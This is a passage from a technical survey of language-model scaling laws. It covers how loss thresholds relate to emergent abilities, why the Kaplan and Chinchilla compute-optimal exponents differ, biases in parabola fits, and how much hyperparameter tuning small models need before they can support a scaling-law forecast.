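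Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed that the lower limit is better expressed as a loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested saved checkpoints on twelve English and Chinese datasets. On eight of them, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. They also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens, and none scored much above chance on these four tests.

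If a task has a loss threshold η, the basic law L = E + A/Cᵃ converts it into a minimum compute:

C_min = (A / (η − E))^(1/a)

Because the exponent is small, a small error in the loss threshold causes a large error in the minimum compute. Under the hypothetical law from the first section, with E = 2 and a = 0.1, lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2.4 raises the corresponding compute from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOPs. A forecaster also cannot reuse the figure of 2.2 from Du and colleagues, since loss values depend on the training text and the tokenizer.

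Other researchers had attributed emergence to the scoring method. Accuracy doesn't measure progress toward the right answer, so a smooth improvement can look like a sudden jump. Du and colleagues tested this explanation on MMLU and C-Eval, one of the Chinese tests. They replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, and still found the thresholds.

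Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, offered an explanation for why such continuous scores may not help. They followed individual questions through each step of multiple-choice scoring in five model families. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. After they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

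The division makes the result depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers too. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but gets it wrong if one of them receives 0.5. As compute grows, models tend to give more probability to both the correct and incorrect options. A small model can therefore become steadily better at predicting the text of the correct answer while still choosing among the options no better than chance.

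Small models whose accuracy is near chance can still provide a useful signal, at least for comparing designs. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), the DataDecide study showed that scores based on answer probabilities can predict how training datasets will rank at 1 billion parameters, using models trained with 0.01% of the compute. Predicting accuracy itself still requires converting answer probabilities into correct answers, which is unreliable because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

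### What later work adds

More recent experiments suggest that the lower limit is partly random. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten differently initialized models of each size in Pythia, a public family of language models. Some of the smaller models learned a simple repetition task, while others of the same size never did. All ten models learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

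If benchmark skills behave the same way, a single run near the lower cutoff doesn't reliably show how well models trained with that much compute perform. Its score may reflect whether that particular model happened to learn a skill. Testing it on more questions won't help, because only more training runs can show how often models of that size succeed.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that repeated runs mattered in their own forecasts, which use another way around the lower cutoff. They make a benchmark easier by giving models hints, then fit one curve to compute and hint level together:

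Q = max(F, L + (A − L) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

In this formula, C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, H is the hint level, σ is the logistic function, F is a floor for models that can't do the task, and L and A set the lower and upper ends of the S-curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark. In one version, the hint is a fraction of the words in a worked solution. With half the words visible, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7% on GSM8K.

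Their most accurate version lets a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each word of the answer. With runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, it forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs to within 3 points, while an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same runs was 13 points too low. Across nine sets of fitted runs, the hinted forecasts were off by an average of 3.3 points when the researchers averaged all available seeds, and 10.2 points when they used one seed per budget. Hints lowered both cutoffs in this test, but the accurate version needs worked solutions and a stronger model with the same tokenizer. The researchers demonstrated it on only one model family, which was trained for scaling experiments.

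### Choosing questions that a weak model can answer

A benchmark score gives every question equal weight, including those that are far too hard for a small model. The item-response scaling laws of Truong and colleagues instead estimate a model's ability from questions of suitable difficulty. With the logistic function they use, a question is most informative when the model's chance of answering it correctly is close to 50%, so weaker models should get easier questions.

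The researchers tested this on the DataDecide models, which have 4 million to 1 billion parameters and cover 25 training mixtures. They used five mixtures to estimate the question coefficients, then tested models trained on the other 20 with 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks. They describe this as a 99.9% reduction, which matches using 50 of the full set of 37,682 questions. The ten benchmarks together use 500 questions, so the reduction is 98.7%. The method reduces only testing, because the forecaster still has to train the same models.

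The test measured whether the forecasts put pairs of training mixtures in the right order at 1 billion parameters, so the results aren't comparable with Apple's 10% error standard. The best item-response version matched the usual two-stage law on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or Winogrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to questions that are too similar in difficulty for choosing among them to help much.

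Ability measured on easy questions carried over to hard ones, which is the more promising result for models near chance. Truong and colleagues estimated each model's ability from ARC-Easy alone and used it to predict the scaling curve on ARC-Challenge. Apple's runs needed roughly a hundred times as much compute to rise 5 points above chance on ARC-Challenge as on ARC-Easy. Truong and colleagues predicted the probability of the correct option, not accuracy. Their method also relies on earlier models' answers, so it can't forecast scores on a benchmark that no model has taken.

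## How small models changed the Kaplan and Chinchilla results

Small runs can distort a forecast even when the fit uses loss, which doesn't stay at chance level in small models the way accuracy can. In the best-known case, the Kaplan and Chinchilla groups both used small models to work out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, and they gave very different advice. Later researchers traced most of the disagreement to errors that were large in the smallest runs and negligible in the largest.

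### The disagreement

For any compute budget C, one model size gives the lowest loss. A smaller model has too few parameters, and a larger one uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text. The Kaplan and Chinchilla papers both described the best size with a power law, N_opt ∝ Cᵖ.

Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent p at 0.73. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla, estimated it in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. An exponent of 0.73 means that most extra compute should go into a larger model, while values near 0.5 mean that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

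The exponent follows from the longer law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. With a fixed budget, D equals C/6N, and setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives

N_opt = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

so p = β/(α + β), which is 0.5 when α and β are equal.

The two groups also worked in different compute ranges. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion. By their own formula, these sizes are best for budgets from about 3 × 10¹¹ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. When fitting loss against compute, they left out one-layer networks, which in effect raised the minimum budget to about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. DeepMind's models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and its second method used nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so both ends of its compute range were higher.

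The next table extends each law from 10²¹ FLOPs to a budget 1,000 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated the starting sizes from the two laws.

| | Kaplan, p = 0.73 | Chinchilla, p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best size at 10²¹ FLOPs | 4.68 billion | 2.86 billion |
| Growth in size for 1,000 times the compute | 155-fold | 32-fold |
| Best size at 10²⁴ FLOPs | 725 billion | 90 billion |
| Training tokens at 10²⁴ FLOPs | 230 billion | 1.8 trillion |

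At 10²¹ FLOPs, the choice between the two sizes hardly matters. The refitted Chinchilla law of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts that their losses differ by less than 0.01. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the same refitted law predicts a loss of 2.00 for the 725-billion-parameter model and 1.96 for the 90-billion-parameter one. A model of the best size would reach 2.00 with about a quarter of the compute.

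DeepMind tested its advice at about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs, roughly 190 times the largest budget in its second method. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large, but weaker evidence about the exact exponent, because DeepMind's own estimates of the best size at that budget ran from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and Chinchilla also used a different optimizer.

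Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail near this scale. Their compute allocation increased training data so slowly that, at about 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, the predicted loss fell below the minimum loss their data law gave for that much data. They warned that this crossing point could be ten times higher or lower.

### Parameters missing from the count

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. DeepMind included embeddings in its parameter counts, but Kaplan and colleagues left them out because models of different depths followed a single trend without them.

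Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what this choice does to the exponent. They relate the total number of parameters, N_T, to the number without embeddings, N:

N_T = N + ωN^(1/3)

The cube root arises because the embedding table grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows as the cube of the width if depth increases in proportion to width. Pearce and Song fitted ω to the sizes of DeepMind's models and got 47,491.

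They then put this formula into the longer law and derived how the best N grows with compute when the compute count also omits embeddings. This relationship isn't a power law, because the exponent changes with model size. The table gives values calculated from their formulas using the refitted Chinchilla coefficients.

| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings as a share of the total | Local value of p |
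|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 99% | 0.78 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

If all parameters were counted, the exponent p would be 0.51 at every compute budget. To imitate the 2020 study, Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted one power law to the best of them. They got a p of 0.78 with the refitted coefficients and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones, close to the 0.73 published in 2020.

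Raising the lower cutoff would not have corrected Kaplan's 2020 fit. The local exponent comes within 0.03 of its final value only at about a billion parameters, and DeepMind estimated that size to be optimal for 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, just above the top of Kaplan's range. Counting embedding parameters corrects the fit at any model size. Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters and, from the same runs, got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without.

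Pearce and Song explain a second disagreement in a similar way. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as C^−0.057, but the reducible loss in the Chinchilla law falls as C^−0.155 or C^−0.178, depending on the coefficients. Kaplan's formula had no irreducible loss term. When Pearce and Song fitted that formula to their simulated small models, excluding embeddings, the exponent was between −0.066 and −0.069.

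Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately altered the parameter counts in the Chinchilla analysis. The main results held under sizable changes. They were most sensitive to additive or systematic errors, which could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters change with compute. Additive errors distort the counts of small models most, because 20 million missing parameters are 29% of a 70-million-parameter model but about 0.1% of a 16-billion-parameter one.

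### Output layer, warmup and tuning

Other things besides the parameter count can go wrong in a small run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's set-up and corrected it one feature at a time. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters on two text collections, at budgets from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

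| Set-up | p on OpenWebText2 | p on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The output layer turns the network's final internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's compute count omitted this layer, which understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

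Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At the smallest budgets, the best run would have ended before warmup did. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to finish warmup, which made the best model size at small budgets look too small and made it seem to grow faster with compute. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

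Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different setting, how quickly the learning rate decays later in training. Kaplan's schedule suited runs of about 130 billion tokens, so a shorter run stopped while the learning rate was still high. Matching the schedule to each run lowered the exponent by only about 0.03. The last row of the table has a constant learning rate and still agrees with Chinchilla, so decay can't be the main explanation. Choosing the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size closed the gap. With Kaplan's large batches, the smallest models had trained for only a few hundred steps.

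The first row is well above 0.73 because it reproduces Kaplan's uncorrected exponent, 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues adjusted that figure for their batch size before publishing 0.73 as their main result. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they tuned the optimizer but restored the old compute count and the long warmup. The published exponent therefore already included a rough correction for tuning, and the compute count and warmup errors account for nearly all of the remaining gap.

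Porian and colleagues' diagnosis differs slightly from that of Pearce and Song, who obtained an exponent of 0.74 or more from the parameter-counting method alone. Their simulation included models thousands of times smaller than any Porian and colleagues trained, and the counting method matters most at those sizes. Porian's real training runs show that warmup also contributed.

The corrections to warmup and tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets and had little effect at larger ones. In the copy of Kaplan's set-up, the inflated losses and understated compute nearly cancelled out, so its curve of loss against compute almost coincided with the fully corrected one. A forecaster looking only at that curve could not have told that the recommended model sizes were wrong. Even so, the basic law with an irreducible loss extrapolated well only when fitted to the fully tuned runs.

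The forecast from those tuned runs put the best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's at Chinchilla's compute budget. The largest budget in the fit was 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the forecast extrapolated by a factor of about 23,000. The runs and the search for good settings together used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly an eighth of one run at the largest budget in DeepMind's scaling experiments. Porian and colleagues point out that larger runs would also have reduced all three errors. A developer can therefore reduce these errors either by raising the smallest budget in the fit or by taking more care with the small runs.

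### How DeepMind discounted its own small runs

Small runs caused trouble in the Chinchilla fit as well. For its third method, DeepMind fitted the longer law to the final losses from the other two, and it did not want a few badly fitting runs to dominate. It therefore replaced squared errors with the Huber loss, a penalty that grows more slowly for large errors. If r is the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, the penalty is

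r²/2 when |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) when |r| > δ

Hoffmann and colleagues set the Huber loss threshold δ to 0.001, so the penalty stops growing quadratically once the prediction is off by about 0.1%. A run that misses the curve by 3% then counts 59 times as much as one that misses by 0.1%, compared with 900 times under least squares.

In the Chinchilla fit, raising the Huber loss threshold δ above the chosen value made the law overfit the low-compute runs and predict larger held-out runs poorly, while lowering it made no difference to the predictions. Runs with at most 10²¹ FLOPs lay further from the fitted curve than the others, so the Huber loss treated many of them as outliers. This resembles a soft lower cutoff, because small runs stay in the fit but those inconsistent with the large ones have less influence than they would under least squares.

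In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each of many compute values. They then fitted separate straight lines, on logarithmic axes, to the first, middle and last thirds of these points. The lines had different slopes, so a projection from very small models differed from one based on larger models. They left this curvature out of their main analysis and suggested that, at large budgets, the best models might be even smaller than they had estimated.

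A bend in the loss frontier is weak evidence for that suggestion, because any law with an irreducible loss bends on these axes, even if p is constant. Under the hypothetical law from the first section, with E = 2 and a = 0.1, the slope goes from −0.033 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to −0.017 at 10²² FLOPs. A straight line through the small runs would forecast too low a loss, but we could learn nothing from it about the best model size. Hoffmann and colleagues also report that the logarithm of the best model size levels off slightly at high budgets. This is more relevant, because it would mean that p falls as compute grows.

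### What the replication changed

DeepMind's third method gave the lowest exponent, 0.46. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this to curvature combined with the fit giving less weight to small runs. The replication by Besiroglu and colleagues suggests the cause was instead a numerical search that stopped before converging. Their refit, with the same Huber loss and δ, gives 0.513, in line with the other two methods.

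DeepMind's researchers confirmed that they had averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them up. This divided an already tiny total by several hundred, so the search stopped before finding the best fit. The same mistake produced a confidence interval for p of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval so narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and their own estimate of p has a standard error of 0.018.

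The correction changes the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. DeepMind's third fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit gives about 20, but for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, it is consistent with ratios from 4 to 40.

In their refit, Besiroglu and colleagues also excluded five low-compute runs, near 10¹⁹ FLOPs, that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. Including the five gives an α of 0.345 and a β of 0.452, and raises the irreducible loss from 1.82 to 1.89. They report that p stays at 0.512, but those coefficients give a β/(α + β) of 0.567. Over a 1,000-fold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.567 leads to a model 45% larger than an exponent of 0.513 does.

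Czech and colleagues got similar values, 0.557 to 0.567, from the recovered Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ FLOPs. Their fit has a lower maximum compute budget, so these values could reflect the curvature DeepMind described. They could also come from the same few outliers, and the published coefficients aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Bias without any noise

DeepMind's second method has become the most widely used of the three. The forecaster trains models of several sizes at each compute budget and fits a parabola to their losses, with the logarithm of model size on the horizontal axis. The forecaster takes the bottom of the parabola as the best size for that budget, then fits a straight line through the logarithms of these best sizes to get p.

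Czech and colleagues tested the method on noise-free losses calculated from the longer law. They used 15 model sizes at each of five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOPs and forecast the best number of training tokens at 10²⁴ FLOPs. The forecast is exact when α equals β. When they differ, the true curve is steeper on one side, but the fitted parabola is symmetric, so its lowest point shifts away from the steeper side.

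If h is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the largest size and the middle one, the estimate of ln N shifts by about 0.11(α − β)h² for 15 evenly spaced sizes. This approximation, which keeps only the first asymmetric term in the curve, closely matches the errors Czech and colleagues report for the token forecast:

| Sizes trained at each budget | Chinchilla law (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) | More asymmetric law (α = 0.465, β = 0.155) |
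|---|---|---|
| From half to twice the best size | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| From a sixteenth to 16 times the best size | −5.1% | −23% |

The error here depends on the range of model sizes within each budget. The shift is the same at every budget, so the fitted value of p is correct and only the level of the line is wrong. Moving either compute cutoff doesn't change the error.

The forecaster doesn't know the best model size beforehand, so the sizes tested may not be centred on it. If they are off-centre by the same factor at every budget, p is again correct, but now a narrow range of sizes gives the larger error. If the centre drifts as compute grows, p is wrong too, and the error increases with the extrapolation. With both a constant offset and drift, the token forecast for the more asymmetric law was up to 35% too high. Published curves from Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek show signs of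 off-centre sizes and drift.

Czech and colleagues recovered the Llama 3 data points from a published chart and extended the fits to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs of the largest Llama 3 model. The parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the longer law. They estimate that following this recommendation would waste 6.5% of the training compute, worth $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. A 60% error wastes so little compute because loss changes slowly near the best size. By the same reasoning, the 5.1% error in the table would waste less than 0.1% of the compute.

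The Llama 3 estimate assumes the direct fit is correct, and nobody trained a second model to check. A simulation with a drifting centre but otherwise ideal data reproduced only 0.2% waste, so most of the gap comes from something else in the real data. After Czech and colleagues removed off-centre points and budgets with no clear minimum, the two methods nearly agreed.

Their remedy is to fit the longer law directly, either with DeepMind's third method and many starting points or with a variant called VPNLS. For any fixed α and β, the law is linear in E, A and B, so VPNLS finds those three by ordinary regression and searches numerically over only the two exponents. This makes the search much less likely to stop early, as DeepMind's did. In simulations with noisy losses, an asymmetric law and a drifting centre, the worst error in p was 716% for the parabola method, 44% for DeepMind's third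 method and 34% for VPNLS. Most of the simulated noise levels were higher than those in real runs. At realistic noise levels, with equal exponents and perfectly centred sizes, the parabola method's estimates still had about eight times the variance of the other two methods' estimates.

These comparisons all assume that the longer law describes every run. A better method removes the error introduced by fitting a parabola, but it can't correct for a parameter count that omits embeddings or a warmup longer than the training run.

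## Can models of 4 million parameters support a scaling law?

Porian and colleagues got a good forecast from small models by tuning them carefully, but their fit included models of up to 901 million parameters. Many researchers doubt that a fit can rely on much smaller models alone. Lourie and colleagues trace this doubt partly to the survey by Li and colleagues, which they read as finding that laws based on models of 100 million parameters or less are unreliable. A model of that size uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs at 20 tokens per parameter, so the claim implies a minimum for the upper cutoff. The survey doesn't state such a minimum, but one of its experiments suggests one.

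### What the survey tested

Li and colleagues fitted the longer law to the recovered Chinchilla runs, Porian's runs and their own. They fitted each set five times: with all models, with models up to about 100 million parameters, with models up to about 400 million, with runs of at most 18 tokens per parameter, and with runs of at least 22. Dropping the models above 100 million parameters greatly changed the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters.

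The next table gives the recommended model sizes at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. The values come from chart labels by Li and colleagues, and the third column combines labels from several charts.

| Training runs | Model sizes in the set | Best size, all models | Range over the five fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 million to 16 billion | 1 trillion | 200 billion to 3 trillion |
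| Porian | 5 to 901 million | 200 billion | 1 to 400 billion |
| The survey's own | 12 million to 1 billion | 100 trillion | 1 to 300 trillion |

The enormous variation in the recommendations isn't good evidence for a limit at 100 million parameters. Two of the five fits restrict the ratio of tokens to parameters, so model size alone may not explain the ranges. The fit to all of the survey's own models also failed, even though it included models of up to 1 billion parameters. It recommended training a model with 100 trillion parameters on about 60 billion tokens, which is less than one token per thousand parameters.

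That fit used little data from large models. Only 8 of the survey's 74 combinations of model size and training length used models with more than 100 million parameters, and only one used a model with 1 billion. The largest run used about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so forecasting for Llama 3's budget required extrapolating compute by a factor of about 300,000. Without the models above 100 million parameters, the factor rises to about 5 million.

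The experiment also tested the recommended model size rather than the predicted loss. Loss changes slowly near the best size, so a fit can get the size badly wrong and still forecast the loss fairly well. Li and colleagues checked their fits only against published laws, so their results show that the fits disagree but not which ones would forecast a larger run correctly.

Poor tuning may have distorted the survey's smallest runs. Li and colleagues tried several learning rates but gave every model the same batch size, about 1 million tokens per update. A model of 12 million parameters therefore reached 20 tokens per parameter after only about 230 updates, 50 of which were warmup.

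### A fit on models of 4 to 34 million parameters

Lourie and colleagues tested whether better tuning would make small models usable. They fitted the longer law to models of roughly 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, chose between methods using models of 67 and 134 million, and ran the final test on models of 268 million.

For each model size, they drew hundreds of random combinations of seven hyperparameters, the choices a researcher makes before training, such as batch size, learning rate and warmup length. They trained each model on 32 tokens per parameter and saved it at eight evenly spaced points. From each saved point, they ran a short extra phase in which the learning rate fell almost to zero, so each combination gave results for eight training lengths.

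| Model size | Layers | Share of parameters in the output layer | Settings tried | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 2 | 93% | 867 | fit |
| 8 million | 4 | 83% | 826 | fit |
| 17 million | 4 | 76% | 867 | fit |
| 34 million | 6 | 60% | 934 | fit |
| 67 million | 10 | 41% | 128 | validation |
| 134 million | 12 | 29% | 128 | validation |
| 268 million | 16 | 19% | 64 | test |

The parameter count excludes the embedding table but includes the output layer and an allowance for the compute used by attention. By this count, nearly all of the 4-million-parameter model's parameters are in the output layer, and only about 100,000 are in its two transformer layers. Whether the count included the embeddings, the output layer or attention made little difference, and all six counts gave a reasonable law. Pearce and Song found that the choice of count changes the recommended model size, but this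 doesn't contradict Lourie's test, which concerned the loss.

Before the extra phase, the longest runs used about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs at 4 million parameters and 2 × 10¹⁷ at 34 million, so even the upper cutoff was less than a tenth of the smallest budget in Apple's main fit. The test models used about 65 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit.

Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with different numbers of settings per size, keeping the best result at each size and training length:

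- With 4 settings, no scaling law was visible.
- With 16, the poorly tuned runs still added too much noise for a reliable fit.
- With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly.
- With 256, it was accurate.

They judged every fit against the best held-out runs from the whole search, so the improvement came from better data in the fit rather than an easier target.

Two other changes improved a law that was already recognizable. Choosing the best setting for each training length, instead of one setting per model size, cut the mean squared error on the test models by 50%. Letting the learning rate decay cut it by 98%, which makes the typical error about seven times smaller. But the fit to runs with decay was also tested on runs with decay, so some of the gain may come from those runs being easier to predict.

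The final law was very accurate at this distance. Its root-mean-square error was about 0.003 bits per character at 67 million parameters, 0.005 at 134 million and 0.004 at 268 million. Lourie and colleagues measure loss in bits per character, with base-2 logarithms and an average over characters instead of tokens.

The figure of 256 settings reflects a wide search. The learning rates came from a range whose maximum was 10,000 times its minimum, so many settings were bound to be poor. A researcher who starts from sensible values could probably manage with fewer.

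The search also takes a lot of compute compared with the models it forecasts. By the 6ND rule, trying 256 settings at all four sizes, including the decay phases, takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly ten times as much as one main run at the test size. The search saves compute only if the target is much larger, or if the researcher will use the law to compare many designs.

### Why small models need more tuning

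A larger share of settings works well in larger models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a fraction q of settings comes that close, at least one of M random settings will do so with probability 1 − (1 − q)^M.

| Settings tried | Chance at 4 million parameters | Chance at 134 million parameters |
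|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

With 64 settings, the search almost always gets within 0.1 of the optimum at either size, but the law is still imprecise. An error of 0.1 is more than 20 times the final law's typical error, so the search has to get much closer.

How quickly it gets closer depends on how many independent directions matter. Lourie and colleagues approximate the loss near the best setting as a bowl. Some directions in the space of settings barely change the loss, so the bowl has only γ directions that matter, which they call the effective number of hyperparameters. Settings within a small gap u of the lowest loss lie within a distance proportional to √u of the optimum, and they fill a volume proportional to u^(γ/2). A random search therefore needs about 1/u^(γ/2) settings to find one of them, so the expected gap after M settings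 shrinks as

gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Quadrupling the number of settings cuts the gap by a factor of 16 when γ is 1, 4 when γ is 2, and 2.5 when γ is 3. In one example, 100 settings at γ = 2 leave the same gap as about 14 at γ = 1 or 858 at γ = 3. In the experiments, γ fell to about 1 as the models grew. Longer training had much less effect on γ, but good settings filled more of the space, especially in the larger models.

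The formula ignores random variation between runs. The best of several hundred runs is partly the result of luck, so its loss may be slightly below the average for its setting. A researcher who tries 900 settings on small models and 64 on large ones has more chances of a lucky run with the small models.

A small search has the opposite effect. It leaves the largest error in the smallest models, which bends or tilts the fitted curve. Suppose that, under the hypothetical law from the first section, with E = 2 and a = 0.1, poor tuning adds 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 to the losses at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs. The forecast at 10²³ FLOPs then falls by about 0.007 if the forecaster knows E but rises by about 0.012 if the forecaster estimates it. The direction of the change also depends on E's treatment when the error is in a single run.

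### Fixed settings and formulas as alternatives to a search

Li and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice about tuning, recommending a fixed learning rate or one set by a simple formula. They found that searching for the best rate for each model made the fit less stable than using one fixed rate. They suspect the true optimum usually fell between the rates they tried, so the rate chosen for each model was off by a different amount.

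This is consistent with the result from 4 and 16 settings, since a coarse search leaves errors that vary from model to model. A fixed rate makes the errors more regular but doesn't remove them. The best rate was 0.004 for the survey's models of 12 million parameters and 0.001 for those of 1 billion, so any single rate is suboptimal for at least one end of the range.

Using a rate of 0.004 for every model gave the fit closest to Chinchilla's, but that agreement may be partly accidental. The rate is too high for the larger models, which raises their losses and makes smaller models look better. This would offset the survey data's bias toward enormous models.

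A reliable formula for the best settings would avoid both problems, but researchers don't yet have one for models this small. According to *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), researchers have not explored how the best settings depend jointly on model size and training length below 59 million parameters, at least for standard architectures. The paper also warns that small models may respond to their settings differently from large ones.

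Lourie and colleagues tried several formulas for the effect of the settings across scales. When they predicted the 268-million-parameter runs from model size and training length alone, the mean squared error was 0.0198. It fell to 0.0100 with a formula that assumed the same settings were best at every size, and to 0.0066 with one that let the best settings change with scale. The ranking of the formulas depended on details of the fitting procedure, and none fully captured the effect, so the researchers tuned each size separately.

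### What careful tuning did not fix

Even with hundreds of settings, Lourie and colleagues dropped the two shortest training lengths from the fit, 4 and 8 tokens per parameter before the decay phase, because those runs followed the law poorly. This raised the lower cutoff to about 10¹⁵ FLOPs without removing any model size. They made the choice partly because it improved the forecasts for the validation models, so the 268-million-parameter models are the cleaner test.

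The irreducible loss remained the main obstacle to longer forecasts. The researchers' independent fits agreed near the data but disagreed widely about this constant. Each fit used 128 settings per model size, half the number that had produced an accurate law, so incomplete tuning may explain some of the disagreement.

The method also applies only to changes in the model or its training settings, not to choices between data mixtures. It treats a lower loss as a sign of a more capable model, which Lourie and colleagues consider safe only when the training data stay the same.

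### Two architectures and one uncertain constant

Lourie and colleagues tried the method on a real design choice by comparing two positions for normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a workable range. Each transformer block adds its output to its input. The original 2017 design normalizes the sum (post-norm), while most current models normalize the block's input (pre-norm).

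The experiment covered models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Pre-norm was tested with 128 settings at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so it was tested with 511 settings at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. Pre-norm scaled better than post-norm over this range.

The forecast for much larger models depended on how they treated the irreducible loss. When each architecture had its own value, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm, at a scale beyond any they had tested. When the two shared one value, pre-norm stayed ahead and its advantage grew with compute. The formula for the difference in loss explains why:

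L_pre − L_post = (E_pre − E_post) + A_pre/C^(a_pre) − A_post/C^(a_post)

The last two terms shrink toward zero as compute grows, leaving only the difference between the two estimates of E.

This experiment could provide very little information about E. For the validation forecast, the researchers fitted only the models of 4 and 34 million parameters. Varying the training length at each size helps determine the law's data term, B/D^β, but two model sizes give only two values of the rest, E + A/N^α, which has three unknowns. Many values of E therefore fit equally well. Sharing E between the architectures still leaves five unknowns for four values. The final comparison used all three sizes, which are just enough to calculate a separate E for each architecture but leave no fourth size to check it.

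Lourie and colleagues favour pre-norm because it was easier to tune, did better near the data and stayed ahead when both architectures had the same E. Models trained on the same text could plausibly share E, but the evidence is mixed. A 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, cited in the survey by Li and colleagues, found that better architectures changed only the irreducible loss, E. If that holds here, assuming a shared E removes the difference the comparison is meant to find.

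The choice of pre-norm agrees with current practice, but the researchers knew the accepted answer before they began. A harder test would use a design question that nobody has settled with large models.

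## Which runs to train and which to leave out

Lourie and colleagues fixed their model sizes first, then tuned each one thoroughly. A forecaster with a limited budget also has to choose the sizes, the number of runs, and how much of each run to use in the fit.

### Refitting laws to published models

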